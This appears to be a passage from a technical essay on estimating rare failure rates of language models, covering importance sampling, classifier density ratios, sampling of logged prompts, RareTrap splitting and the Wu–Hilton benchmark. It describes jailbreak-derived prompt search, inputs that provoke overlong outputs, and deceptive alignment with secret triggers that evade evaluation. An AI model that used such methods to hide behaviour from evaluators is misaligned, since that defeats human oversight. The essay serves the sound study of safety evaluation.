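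Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, found that the shortcut changes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the text's probability, by no more than 0.5% in most cases, and by more when the text has long, complex words. For a prompt with a log-likelihood of −300 nats, a 0.5% change is 1.5 nats, which changes the probability by a factor of about 4.5. That error is tolerable for ordinary English, but it may be larger for attacks, which often contain code or unusual characters, because most of the non-canonical sequences that Geh and colleagues saw models generate were not English text.

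When $p$ and $q$ are both language models with the same vocabulary, an evaluator can avoid the problem by treating the token sequence, instead of the text, as the case. The weights are then exact, because each sequence corresponds to only one text.

### Inputs that depend on the model

Users also adapt to the model. They reword requests it refuses, share prompts that work, and give harder jobs to a more capable model. The input distribution for a new model therefore depends partly on the model itself, and nobody has logs of it before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* lists other reasons the distribution changes, including world events, new connections to outside software, and privacy rules that alter which data a developer may sample. Old prompts gave reasonable forecasts for successive versions of GPT-5, but OpenAI warns that this is not evidence that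 they would do so after a sudden change in what a model can do.

An agent's input isn't even complete when the run starts, because the agent acts, sees what happens, and acts again, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls. If $x_0$ is the starting input, $a_t$ the agent's action at step $t$, $o_t$ what comes back, and $h_t$ the history so far, the probability of the rollout is

$$p(x_0)\prod_t m(a_t\mid h_t)\;e(o_t\mid h_t,a_t),$$

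where $m$ is the model and $e$ is the environment. An evaluator with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate $m$. Nobody has a formula for $e$, which includes such things as the chance that a website returns a particular page or that a colleague sends a particular reply.

If the evaluator changes only the model, and not the starting inputs or the environment, then $p(x_0)$ and all the unknown $e$ factors cancel, because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight. The weight is then the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same actions. If the search instead plants files or rewrites web pages, the factors for those files and pages don't cancel.

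The evaluator also needs an environment that responds to the new agent. The old agent's logs contain results only for the commands it ran, and the new agent may run different ones. OpenAI's simulated tools are one substitute, but they depend heavily on the right records. Without those records, the judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

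The weight requires only the ratio of the two probabilities, and an evaluator can try to estimate that ratio directly. The method is to train a classifier to tell logged prompts from red-team prompts:

1. Collect $n_p$ prompts from the logs and $n_q$ from the red team.
2. Train a classifier to output $c(x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ came from the logs.
3. Calculate the weight from Bayes' rule, which gives $\dfrac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \dfrac{n_q}{n_p}\cdot\dfrac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$.

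*Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the best possible classifier gives the exact ratio. With equal numbers of prompts from each source, an output of 0.001 means a weight of about 0.001. A real classifier can classify prompts very well and still give very inaccurate weights. Outputs of 0.001 and 0.00001 both mean that the prompt is almost certainly from the red team, so confusing the two hardly affects the classifier's accuracy but changes the weight by a factor of 100.

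The errors are worst when the two sets of prompts are very different. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. Its experiments show that the method typically works well for distributions that are close together but is often severely inaccurate for those far apart. More data helps very little. In one simple test, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

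*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) uses two normal distributions, centred on $m$ and $-m$, to show why density-ratio estimates fail when distributions are far apart. The true log-ratio is the straight line $2mx$. When $m$ is large, the two samples don't overlap, so any steep line separates them perfectly, and training keeps making the line steeper instead of stopping at a slope of $2m$. In two dimensions, the estimates were noticeably wrong even for distributions centred on (0, 0) and (3, 3), which are 9 nats apart.

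Red-team prompts are unlike ordinary prompts by design, so an evaluator should expect this problem. Suppose attacks like the red team's make up 1 in 10 million real prompts, and the evaluator trains the classifier on a million logged ones. There is about a 90% chance that the logs contain no such attack. The evaluator couldn't tell from those logs whether the true share was 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion, so the classifier's estimate of the weight has to be based on features the attacks share with ordinary prompts.

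The telescoping method tries to make two very different distributions easier to compare by placing a series of intermediate distributions between them. It trains a classifier to estimate the density ratio for each neighbouring pair, then multiplies the ratios. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier learns from its own pair of distributions but has to give ratios for cases from the original two, which may look nothing like its training data. It proposes training one classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once. For text, an evaluator would also have to define the intermediate distributions, which means deciding what a prompt halfway between a recipe request and a jailbreak looks like.

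If the ratios are right, the result is a failure rate for real users. But a classifier can score well on its own task and still give wrong ratios, and the logs contain too few attacks to check them.

### Sampling a logged pool

An evaluator with logs can avoid densities altogether. Take a pool of $N$ prompts drawn at random from the traffic. Each one represents $1/N$ of the pool, whatever it says. The evaluator can then test some prompts with a higher probability than others and correct for this exactly, because the evaluator chose those probabilities. If prompt $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being in the test, the estimate is

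$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{tested}}\frac{C_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Score every prompt in the pool with something cheap, such as a small classifier or a record of whether an older model failed on it.
2. Divide the pool into groups by score and decide how many prompts to test from each.
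3. Draw the prompts at random within each group, run the new model on them, and grade the responses.
4. Multiply each group's failure rate by its share of the pool, and add up the results.

Suppose a cheap score marks 10,000 of 10 million prompts as risky. The evaluator tests 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest:

| Group | Prompts in pool | Tested | Failures | Contribution to the rate | 95% upper bound on the contribution |
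|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked risky | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | $1\times10^{-5}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| The rest | 9,990,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | $6\times10^{-4}$ |

The estimate is 1 in 100,000, but the true rate could be sixty times higher because the tests may have missed failures in the second group. A plain random sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of $3\times10^{-4}$. The weighted design's upper bound is higher because only half of its tests went to the group that makes up 99.9% of the pool. However, it found 50 failures, which make a rate below 7 in a million very unlikely and give developers something to fix.

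Lowering the upper bound on the second group to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure, however good the score is. The only way to avoid this is to find other evidence that the score catches nearly all failures. If the score marks all of 60 incidents found some other way, the rule of three suggests that it misses at most 5% of failures, which puts the whole rate at no more than about 1.3 in 100,000. This much stronger result requires the 60 incidents to be a fair sample of the new model's failures, but reported incidents are probably more familiar and easier to notice than the ones the score would miss.

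Putting nearly all the tests into the risky group would also be a mistake. If prompts in the rest of the pool cause a failure once in a million, they account for only 9% of all failures, but the allocation with the smallest standard error would give them about 9,100 of the 10,000 tests. In the example, each tested prompt outside the risky group represents about 2,000 others, so a single failure there would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 in 100,000.

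The weights are correct only if every prompt in the pool has some chance of selection and the evaluator uses the prompts drawn at random, without swapping a dull one for a more interesting one. Removing duplicates also causes an error unless the evaluator records how many times each prompt appeared, because a jailbreak that 500 people sent would otherwise count as one prompt.

The result is a failure rate for the traffic that produced the pool, and testing the pool can't reveal failures on prompts it doesn't contain. A kind of prompt that users send once in every 100 million uses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a pool of 10 million, but would arrive about ten times in every billion uses. Even if no prompt in the pool causes a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 10 million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that oversampling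 risky prompts wouldn't be enough if a new model has abilities that the old prompts don't exercise.

### Prompts from a known generator

A program can generate prompts that don't appear in any log, and the evaluator can calculate their probabilities. But the estimated failure rate then applies only to that program's prompts.

The simplest generator, like Wu and Hilton's, draws each token independently, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its token probabilities. These prompts are mostly nonsense, but templates can produce more sensible ones. If a maths template contains two numbers, each drawn independently and uniformly from the integers 1 to 1,000, every version of the question has a probability of one in a million. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to benchmark questions with variable parameters. Failures were concentrated in certain parts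 of the parameter space, so it uses the cross-entropy method to find those parts and a defensive mixture to limit the importance weights. The estimate is a real error rate for that family of questions, but we can infer little about anything else from it.

For more varied prompts, Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. A developer could train a language model on logged prompts until its output looks like real traffic. The model's token probabilities give the probability of any prompt it writes, if the evaluator calculates them with the sampling settings that produced the prompt. Many systems drop unlikely tokens when generating text, which gives some unusual prompts a probability of zero.

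Such a generator can look realistic and still be badly wrong about rare prompts. Suppose users make a certain dangerous request once in a million prompts, but the generator makes it once in 100 million. Training tries to reduce the average of $-\ln g(x)$ over logged prompts, where $g(x)$ is the generator's probability for prompt $x$. The mistake adds only

$$10^{-6}\times\ln 100\approx 4.6\times10^{-6}\ \text{nats}$$

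to that average, which might be 300 nats for a prompt of ordinary length. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct it, while the failures from that request come out 100 times too rare. A developer can check the generator by comparing how often each topic appears in its prompts and in the logs, but only for topics common enough to count.

### RareTrap

RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a distribution of prompts that is easy to search but not realistic. Its search method, splitting, requires small steps between similar inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such methods are difficult to apply directly to language models because text is discrete, and searches a model's internal activations instead. RareTrap takes its steps in a space of ordinary numbers and converts the result into text. It needs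 only the target model's responses, so it works on models available only through a company's servers.

The conversion uses a second, usually small, open model called the surrogate. Inside a language model, each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. RareTrap makes a prompt as follows:

1. Draw a list $z$ of 200 independent numbers from the standard normal distribution.
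2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, calculate a point in the surrogate's embedding space, $e_\ell(z)=\mu+C^{1/2}QR_\ell z$. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's token embeddings, $Q$ maps the 200 numbers into the larger space, and $R_\ell$ is a rotation for position $\ell$. RareTrap picks $Q$ and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed.
3. At each position, choose the token whose embedding is nearest to that point.
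4. Join the 40 tokens into a text and send it to the target model.

The probability of a prompt is the total probability, under the normal distribution, of all the lists $z$ that produce it. Splitting avoids this calculation by working on $z$, whose density is simple. A small change to $z$ either leaves the prompt the same or replaces some of its tokens.

Eshra and colleagues looked for two failures that waste computing power. These were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and extreme repetition, measured by how few of a response's two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. Both can be scored by degree, which splitting requires. Each run starts with up to 1,000 prompts and adds 900 at each new level. If 20 of the first 200 prompts fail, RareTrap stops and reports the direct count. This happened in 16 of 40 tests on ten open models.

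For two commercial models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated rates of overlong responses were:

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as a failure | Estimated rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 2.3 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3.4 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 131 in 10,000 | 1,900 |

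At the 20,000-token limit, GPT-5.4's rate is 39 times Sonnet's. Part of this gap comes from a safety filter that blocked 73% of the original prompts for Sonnet, since a blocked prompt can't produce a long response. Among the prompts that got through, Sonnet's rate would be about 12 in 10,000, still around a tenth of GPT-5.4's. The reasoning settings also differ. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that hit the limit, hidden reasoning used all the tokens and left no visible answer, so a lower reasoning setting might have given a much lower rate.

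Splitting saved little work on GPT-5.4. At a failure rate of 1.3%, direct sampling with the same 1,900 runs would have found about 25 failures, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of 20%. Splitting helped more with Sonnet at high effort, where 3,700 direct runs would have found about one failure, and finding ten would have taken 30,000 runs.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four tests, two for each kind of failure, and ran it five times in each. In all four tests, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. This is good evidence that the method works at those failure rates, but the researchers don't claim it is accurate for much rarer failures.

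Single estimates are less certain. The Sonnet estimate at high effort would have a relative error of about 17% if every case were independent. But RareTrap records a new case after every step of a chain, so the cases are not independent and the real error is larger. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties also cause error. When many responses have the same score, more than a tenth of the cases can meet the threshold, but the calculation treats them as exactly a tenth, which makes the estimate too low.

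Changing the surrogate affects the estimate far more than any of this. Eshra and colleagues report changes of up to two orders of magnitude, though the largest in their main results is a factor of 59. That was for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, which gave overlong responses to 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings but only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. For Mistral 7B, the rate rose from 1.9% with its own embeddings to 9.0% with Qwen's. Each surrogate defines a different population of prompts, so each rate is correct for its own population, apart from sampling error.

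Using the same surrogate for every model allows a fair comparison on one set of prompts, but the size of the difference depends on settings such as prompt length. With prompts of 20 surrogate tokens, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave overlong responses at about 13 times the rate of Qwen3-14B. With 80 tokens, the ratio was about 300, because the DeepSeek model's rate rose while Qwen's fell.

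The prompts are short strings of characters from several scripts, with no clear request. Many of the overlong responses begin with a sensible remark that the text is unreadable. The DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused within its first 2,000 tokens, then kept writing until it reached the limit. Eshra and colleagues say their rates should be read "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". To estimate a rate for real users, a developer would have to find out how often users send strings like these and measure the failure rate on everything else they send.

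## Estimating rare outputs over synthetic prompts

Researchers can use a program that writes random prompts to check a method's estimates against true failure rates, although these prompts don't reproduce real traffic. Wu and Hilton built such a test for language models in 2024. As a simple stand-in for a failure, they used the event that the model's next token is a particular token chosen in advance.

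### The benchmark

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and at temperature 0 it outputs the token with the highest one. If $M_t(x)$ is the logit of the target token $t$ after prompt $x$, the rate to estimate is

$$P = \Pr_{x\sim D}[\,M_t(x) > M_i(x)\ \text{for every } i\neq t\,].$$

Wu and Hilton used three small models with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight input distributions, each with a fixed prompt length between 21 and 34 tokens. One produces English words at their usual frequencies but in random order, and another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others.

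To find the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ prompts (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. With prompts of random hexadecimal characters, the two- and four-layer models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so they used them all. These reference rates are noisy at the bottom of the range, where a token appeared only about four times.

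Each estimation method had a budget of about $2^{16}$ (65,536) runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling has a roughly even chance of producing a token at least once if the token's rate is $10^{-5}$, and a 0.7% chance if the rate is $10^{-7}$.

### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Two of Wu and Hilton's four methods use importance sampling. Independent tokens make the weights easy to calculate. If $p_i$ gives the original token probabilities at position $i$, and the proposal also draws each token independently, with probabilities $q_i$, the weight is

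$$w(x)=\prod_i \frac{p_i(x_i)}{q_i(x_i)}.$$

For a 30-token prompt, this means multiplying 30 known ratios.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses a proposal of this kind. It makes a token more likely at a given position if the token tends to raise the target's logit there:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}, \qquad s_i(x_i)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')\big]_{i,x_i}.$$

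The gradient $\nabla_{x'}M_t(x')$ gives a linear estimate of how the target's logit would change if token $x_i$ replaced the one at position $i$. The score $s_i$ is the average of this estimate over many prompts. The constant $T$, which is unrelated to the sampling temperature, controls how strongly the scores change the proposal. If one token scores 2.3 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 10 at $T=1$, but only 1.6 at $T=5$.

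The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS improves them in turn:

1. Start with all scores at zero, which makes the proposal the same as the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 prompts from the proposal, run the model and record the weighted failures.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and combine them with those from earlier batches, giving recent batches more weight.
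4. Recalculate the proposal from the new scores and return to step 2, for 256 batches in all.

The final estimate is the average over all the batches. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate, because its proposal depends only on earlier batches.

Scoring tokens one at a time fails when the model's output depends on combinations of tokens. Suppose the last two positions each have 1,000 equally likely tokens, and the model outputs the target only when the two tokens match. No single token makes a match more likely on average, so every token gets about the same score, and the proposal stays close to the original distribution.

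Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) gets round this by scoring the whole prompt:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

There is no simple way to draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current prompt $x$.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each possible token would raise the target's logit at that position. Call this estimate $g$.
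3. Draw a replacement with probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{g/T}$, giving a new prompt $x'$.
4. Move to $x'$ with probability $\min\!\left(1,\frac{q(x')\,\phi(x\mid x')}{q(x)\,\phi(x'\mid x)}\right)$, where $\phi(x'\mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. Otherwise stay at $x$.

Wu and Hilton adapted the gradient step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automatic method for writing jailbreaks. They ran 32 chains in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048. Having independent tokens also simplifies this method, because the chain can draw a replacement token without a calculation of how well it fits the surrounding ones.

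In the weight $p(x)/q(x)$, the prompt's own probability cancels and leaves $Z e^{-M_t(x)/T}$, where $Z$ is an unknown constant. Wu and Hilton estimate $Z$ from the same prompts, which makes the estimate

$$\hat P=\frac{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}\,C_j}{\sum_j e^{-M_t(x_j)/T}}.$$

This estimator is self-normalised, so its accuracy also depends on ordinary prompts. These have low target logits and therefore large weights. If the chain rarely visits them, the denominator is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton say that most of the error in practice came from other steps.

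### Estimating without a failing prompt

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes a prompt. In these models, the final activation is a list of 512 numbers, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix in its last step to get the logits.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) creates a large number of artificial activations by recombining parts of real ones:

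1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the final activation for each.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that the 512 coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest whitened activation that would make the model output the target, and let $d$ be its direction.
4. Split each activation $u$ into a part $a$ along $d$ and a part $b$ at right angles to it.
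5. Pair every $a$ with every $b$, and report the fraction of the $n^2$ pairs that would produce the target.

With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion pairs. For a given $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form a single interval, so QLD can count them quickly using a sorted list of the $a$ values, without checking every pair.

Pairing reduces the number of runs needed only if both parts contribute to the event. If the target appears only when $a$ is extreme, estimating a rate of $10^{-8}$ still takes about 100 million runs. If $a$ and $b$ contribute equally and both follow normal distributions, about 10,000 runs are enough. Wu and Hilton chose $d$ to make the contributions more equal, since a single direction usually matters much less than the other 511 together.

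QLD also assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose $b$ is a single number, and one prompt in 10,000 makes both $a$ and $b$ unusually large in magnitude, each independently positive or negative at random. If the target appears when both are large and positive, its true rate is 2.5 in 100,000. Although $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, QLD would multiply two separate chances of 1 in 20,000 and get 2.5 in a billion, which is 10,000 times too low. QLD's estimate would be too high if prompts that made one part large tended to keep the other small.

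Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on each prompt, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the chance of a gap of zero. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is 5 standard deviations below the average and the estimate is about 1 in 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the estimate would be about a hundred times higher. Wu and Hilton used a slightly modified formula, with constants fitted to the true rates.

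The Alignment Research Center points out that QLD and GLD could work on any input distribution, including logged user prompts, because they need only a supply of prompts, not their probabilities. But the failure would have to be detectable from the model's final activation or logits, which is a severe restriction for failures that develop over a long response.

### Scoring estimates of very different sizes

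To compare methods, we need a measure of error that works for rates from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$. Squared error doesn't work because it can be larger for a far better estimate. If the true rate is $10^{-5}$ and the estimate is twice that, the squared error is $10^{-10}$. If the true rate is $10^{-9}$ and the estimate is $10^{-6}$, a thousand times too high, the squared error is only about $10^{-12}$, a hundred times smaller.

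Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate $P$ to the estimate $\hat P$:

$$L=\frac{P}{\hat P}-\ln\frac{P}{\hat P}-1.$$

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the rate minimizes their expected loss by reporting their average belief.

However, the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several of the methods often give. Wu and Hilton therefore replace each estimate $\hat P$ with $a\hat P^c+b$, choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss for each method and distribution. They leave out one token at a time when fitting, so a token's own rate doesn't influence its score.

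*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that this adjustment requires knowing the true rates of similar rare tokens, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. It proposes the shifted-power Bregman loss instead:

$$B_\varepsilon(P\mid\hat P)=\int_P^{\hat P}(t-P)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

In this formula, $t$ is a probability between the true rate and the estimate, not a token. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much more the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates. With $\varepsilon=0$, $\alpha=2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, $\alpha=0$ gives half the squared error, and $\alpha=1.5$ penalizes estimates ten times too low and ten times too high equally. When averaging over tokens, the paper multiplies each loss by $P^{\alpha-2}$ so that common tokens don't dominate. A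 second, optional factor gives more weight to the rarest tokens.

The losses below ignore $\varepsilon$ except in the last row, which uses the paper's value of $3.5\times10^{-12}$:

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-power, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |
| Zero | Infinite | 30 to 3,400, depending on the true rate |

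Weighting the loss by the true rate can favor estimates below the expected failure rate. Suppose an evaluator thinks a failure rate is equally likely to be $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-9}$. The expected number of failures per use is about $5\times10^{-6}$, and the average Itakura–Saito loss is lowest when the evaluator reports that number. With the weighted loss at $\alpha=1.5$, the best report is $10^{-7}$, which is fifty times lower. The weighted loss is fine for comparing methods on a benchmark, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the expected number of failures.

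### Importance sampling against extrapolation

Wu and Hilton's average losses, after their adjustment, were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

The last column converts Wu and Hilton's squared logarithmic errors into a factor. A value of 5 means estimates were typically about five times too high or too low. The constant guess stands in for direct sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

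Both importance samplers beat QLD on average at every size, and GLD was barely better than the constant. ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS doesn't account for. Results varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS did far better than ITGIS on prompts of the form "A for …, R for …" (a loss of 0.55 against 2.30) but worse on random Spanish text (2.19 against 1.66).

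The importance samplers also need a new sample for each target, so the number of runs grows with the number of targets. For 256 targets, ITGIS takes about 17 million runs, while QLD uses the same 65,536 for all of them. Direct sampling can also use the same runs for every target. In 17 million runs, a token with a rate of one in a million would appear about 17 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. For hundreds of outputs from one set of prompts, ITGIS is therefore worth considering only when the rates are well below one in a million.

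The adjustment also affects the ranking. When *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores the raw estimates with $\alpha=1.5$, ITGIS and MHIS come last:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS, the paper's own method | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The main reason is that the importance samplers often found no prompt that produced the rarest targets, so they returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment replaces those zeros with a sensible constant, while the newer loss penalizes them heavily. The penalty depends on $\varepsilon$, so the exact losses of ITGIS and MHIS don't mean much. The paper also corrects a bug in the public QLD code and reports that the fix improves QLD's results.

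I think the raw scores are closer to what an evaluator would see when estimating a single unknown rate, but they also make all four methods look poor. Someone who always answered "1 in 10 million" would be wrong by at most a factor of 100 on this benchmark, and would therefore score at most 16.2 on any token. Their average would be about 5, better than any average in the table. This guess works only because the benchmark fixes the range of rates in advance, but new methods ought to beat it. The paper compares GA-AMLS only with QLD, ITGIS and MHIS, not with a constant guess.

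A few very inaccurate estimates can account for much of a high average penalty, because an estimate that is 10,000 times too high gets a penalty of 196. A method with a high average penalty could still be useful on most tokens, if an evaluator could tell which tokens those were.

### Splitting on activations

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) applies splitting to the model's final activations instead of its prompts. Its severity score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, which reaches zero when the model outputs the target. The method starts with 2,000 activations from real prompts. In each round it keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy with 900 steps of a Markov chain. Estimating a rate of $10^{-8}$ takes about 20 rounds, because $0.4^{20}$ is about $10^{-8}$.

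Each step of the chain requires the probability of the new activation relative to the old one, which has no known formula. GA-AMLS therefore whitens the activations and assumes that each coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces extreme values more often. It estimates the failure rate under this assumed distribution, and some of the activations the chain reaches may not correspond to any prompt.

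The estimate can depend heavily on how often the assumed distribution produces extreme values. In a test on 12 target tokens with prompts of random hexadecimal characters, the default setting produced one estimate that was at least a thousand times too low, while a normal distribution produced 11. The choice of distribution made little difference on two other kinds of prompt. An evaluator can't check this choice directly on a new failure, because the sample contains few or no activations extreme enough to test it.

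Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this error either. In repeated runs on the same token, GA-AMLS estimates typically differed by less than a factor of 1.3, while their errors varied between tokens by a factor of 5 in the best setting and more than 1,000 in the worst. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error, so an interval based on repeated runs would be far too narrow.

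GA-AMLS is most useful for the rarest tokens. For tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times in the 4.3 billion reference prompts, its average loss was about 18 at every model size, compared with 95 to 139 for QLD. For rates above about 5 in 10 million, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. QLD also did better overall with $\alpha=2$, mainly because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes underestimates more. GA-AMLS takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per target, and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers, which could have drawn more prompts in the extra time.

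### The argument from hash functions

Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation than in importance sampling, even though it performed worse in their experiments. One reason is the SHA-256 example, where finding an input that produces the rare output is infeasible but estimating the output's probability is easy. Another is that a developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing prompts and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. An estimate that needs no failing prompts might allow a different kind of training.

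The hardest case Wu and Hilton consider is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training. An evaluator might never find the input that sets off the bad behaviour. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some small probability. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident on random text.

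The benchmark gives this argument some support. Search failed on many of the rarest tokens, even though random prompts had produced every one of them, and the activation methods still returned usable estimates for some of these tokens. But we have good reason to treat a hash function's outputs as random, because cryptographers designed it that way, and no similar reason to treat the two parts of an activation as independent. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its loss improved for a while and then levelled off at a value worse than the importance samplers', which suggests that the independence assumption was the problem.

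QLD would also miss the kind of failure that motivates the argument. Suppose a model produces the target only after a secret sequence of five tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The true rate is $10^{-15}$, or slightly higher if the sequence can appear in several places. A sample of 65,536 prompts will almost certainly not contain the sequence. If the sequence has no effect on other prompts, the model will have the same activations on the sample as a model without the secret behaviour, and QLD will give both the same estimate. The evidence is in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so an estimator would have to analyse those.

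Newer work by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Hilton, does calculate probabilities from the weights. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, they start with a known distribution of inputs and calculate how its shape changes through each layer of a network, without running any samples. For some rare events, this can be more efficient than direct sampling. However, the networks are simple and have random weights, whereas a model would acquire a secret trigger through training.

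### Maths questions with variable numbers

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests models on maths questions instead of random tokens. It uses nine templates based on school problems, each with about 100,000 versions made by varying names and numbers independently. The model answers each question several times, and it fails if the majority answer is wrong or the vote is tied.

A single value often accounted for most of the failures. On a question about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. On a question about coffee, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from versions with a ratio ending in 1, apparently because the model treated "1 cup" as a measure to convert into teaspoons. A proposal like ITGIS's, which adjusts each value's probability separately, can work very well when failures depend this heavily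 on one value.

Here the cross-entropy method fits the proposal distribution by counting how often each value appears among the failures found so far. It needs no gradients, so it works on models that outsiders can only query, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling for the same precision. For Qwen on one template, the reduction rose from 3.7-fold with 4 answers per question to 16.4-fold with 16. Using more answers removes random slips and leaves the mistakes the model makes consistently.

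The measured failure rates were mostly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, well above the 1 in 100,000 that "five nines" means. The method has no score for near misses, so a batch without a failure leaves the proposal unchanged. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, finding the first failure would take about 100,000 questions, as many as a whole template contains. The paper also leaves out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The savings therefore apply to failures that are uncommon but still easy to find by direct sampling. Rarer failures would need either a graded score or a template whose difficult values the evaluator can guess in advance.

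## Reweighting the outputs of a single prompt

An evaluator who fixes the prompt no longer needs to know how often users send it. The exact probability of an output $y$ under a language model, $p(y)$, is the product of its token probabilities. If the proposal is another language model with the same vocabulary, the evaluator can calculate $q(y)$ in the same way, and so can calculate the weight $p(y)/q(y)$ of any output. Suppose the tokens of a three-token output have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9 under the original model and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 under the proposal. The weight is 0.00045/0.108, or about 0.004, so one such failure in 1,000 draws adds about 4 in a million to the estimate. The evaluator has to calculate the original model's probabilities at the temperature that the deployed system uses, because the failure rate depends on temperature.

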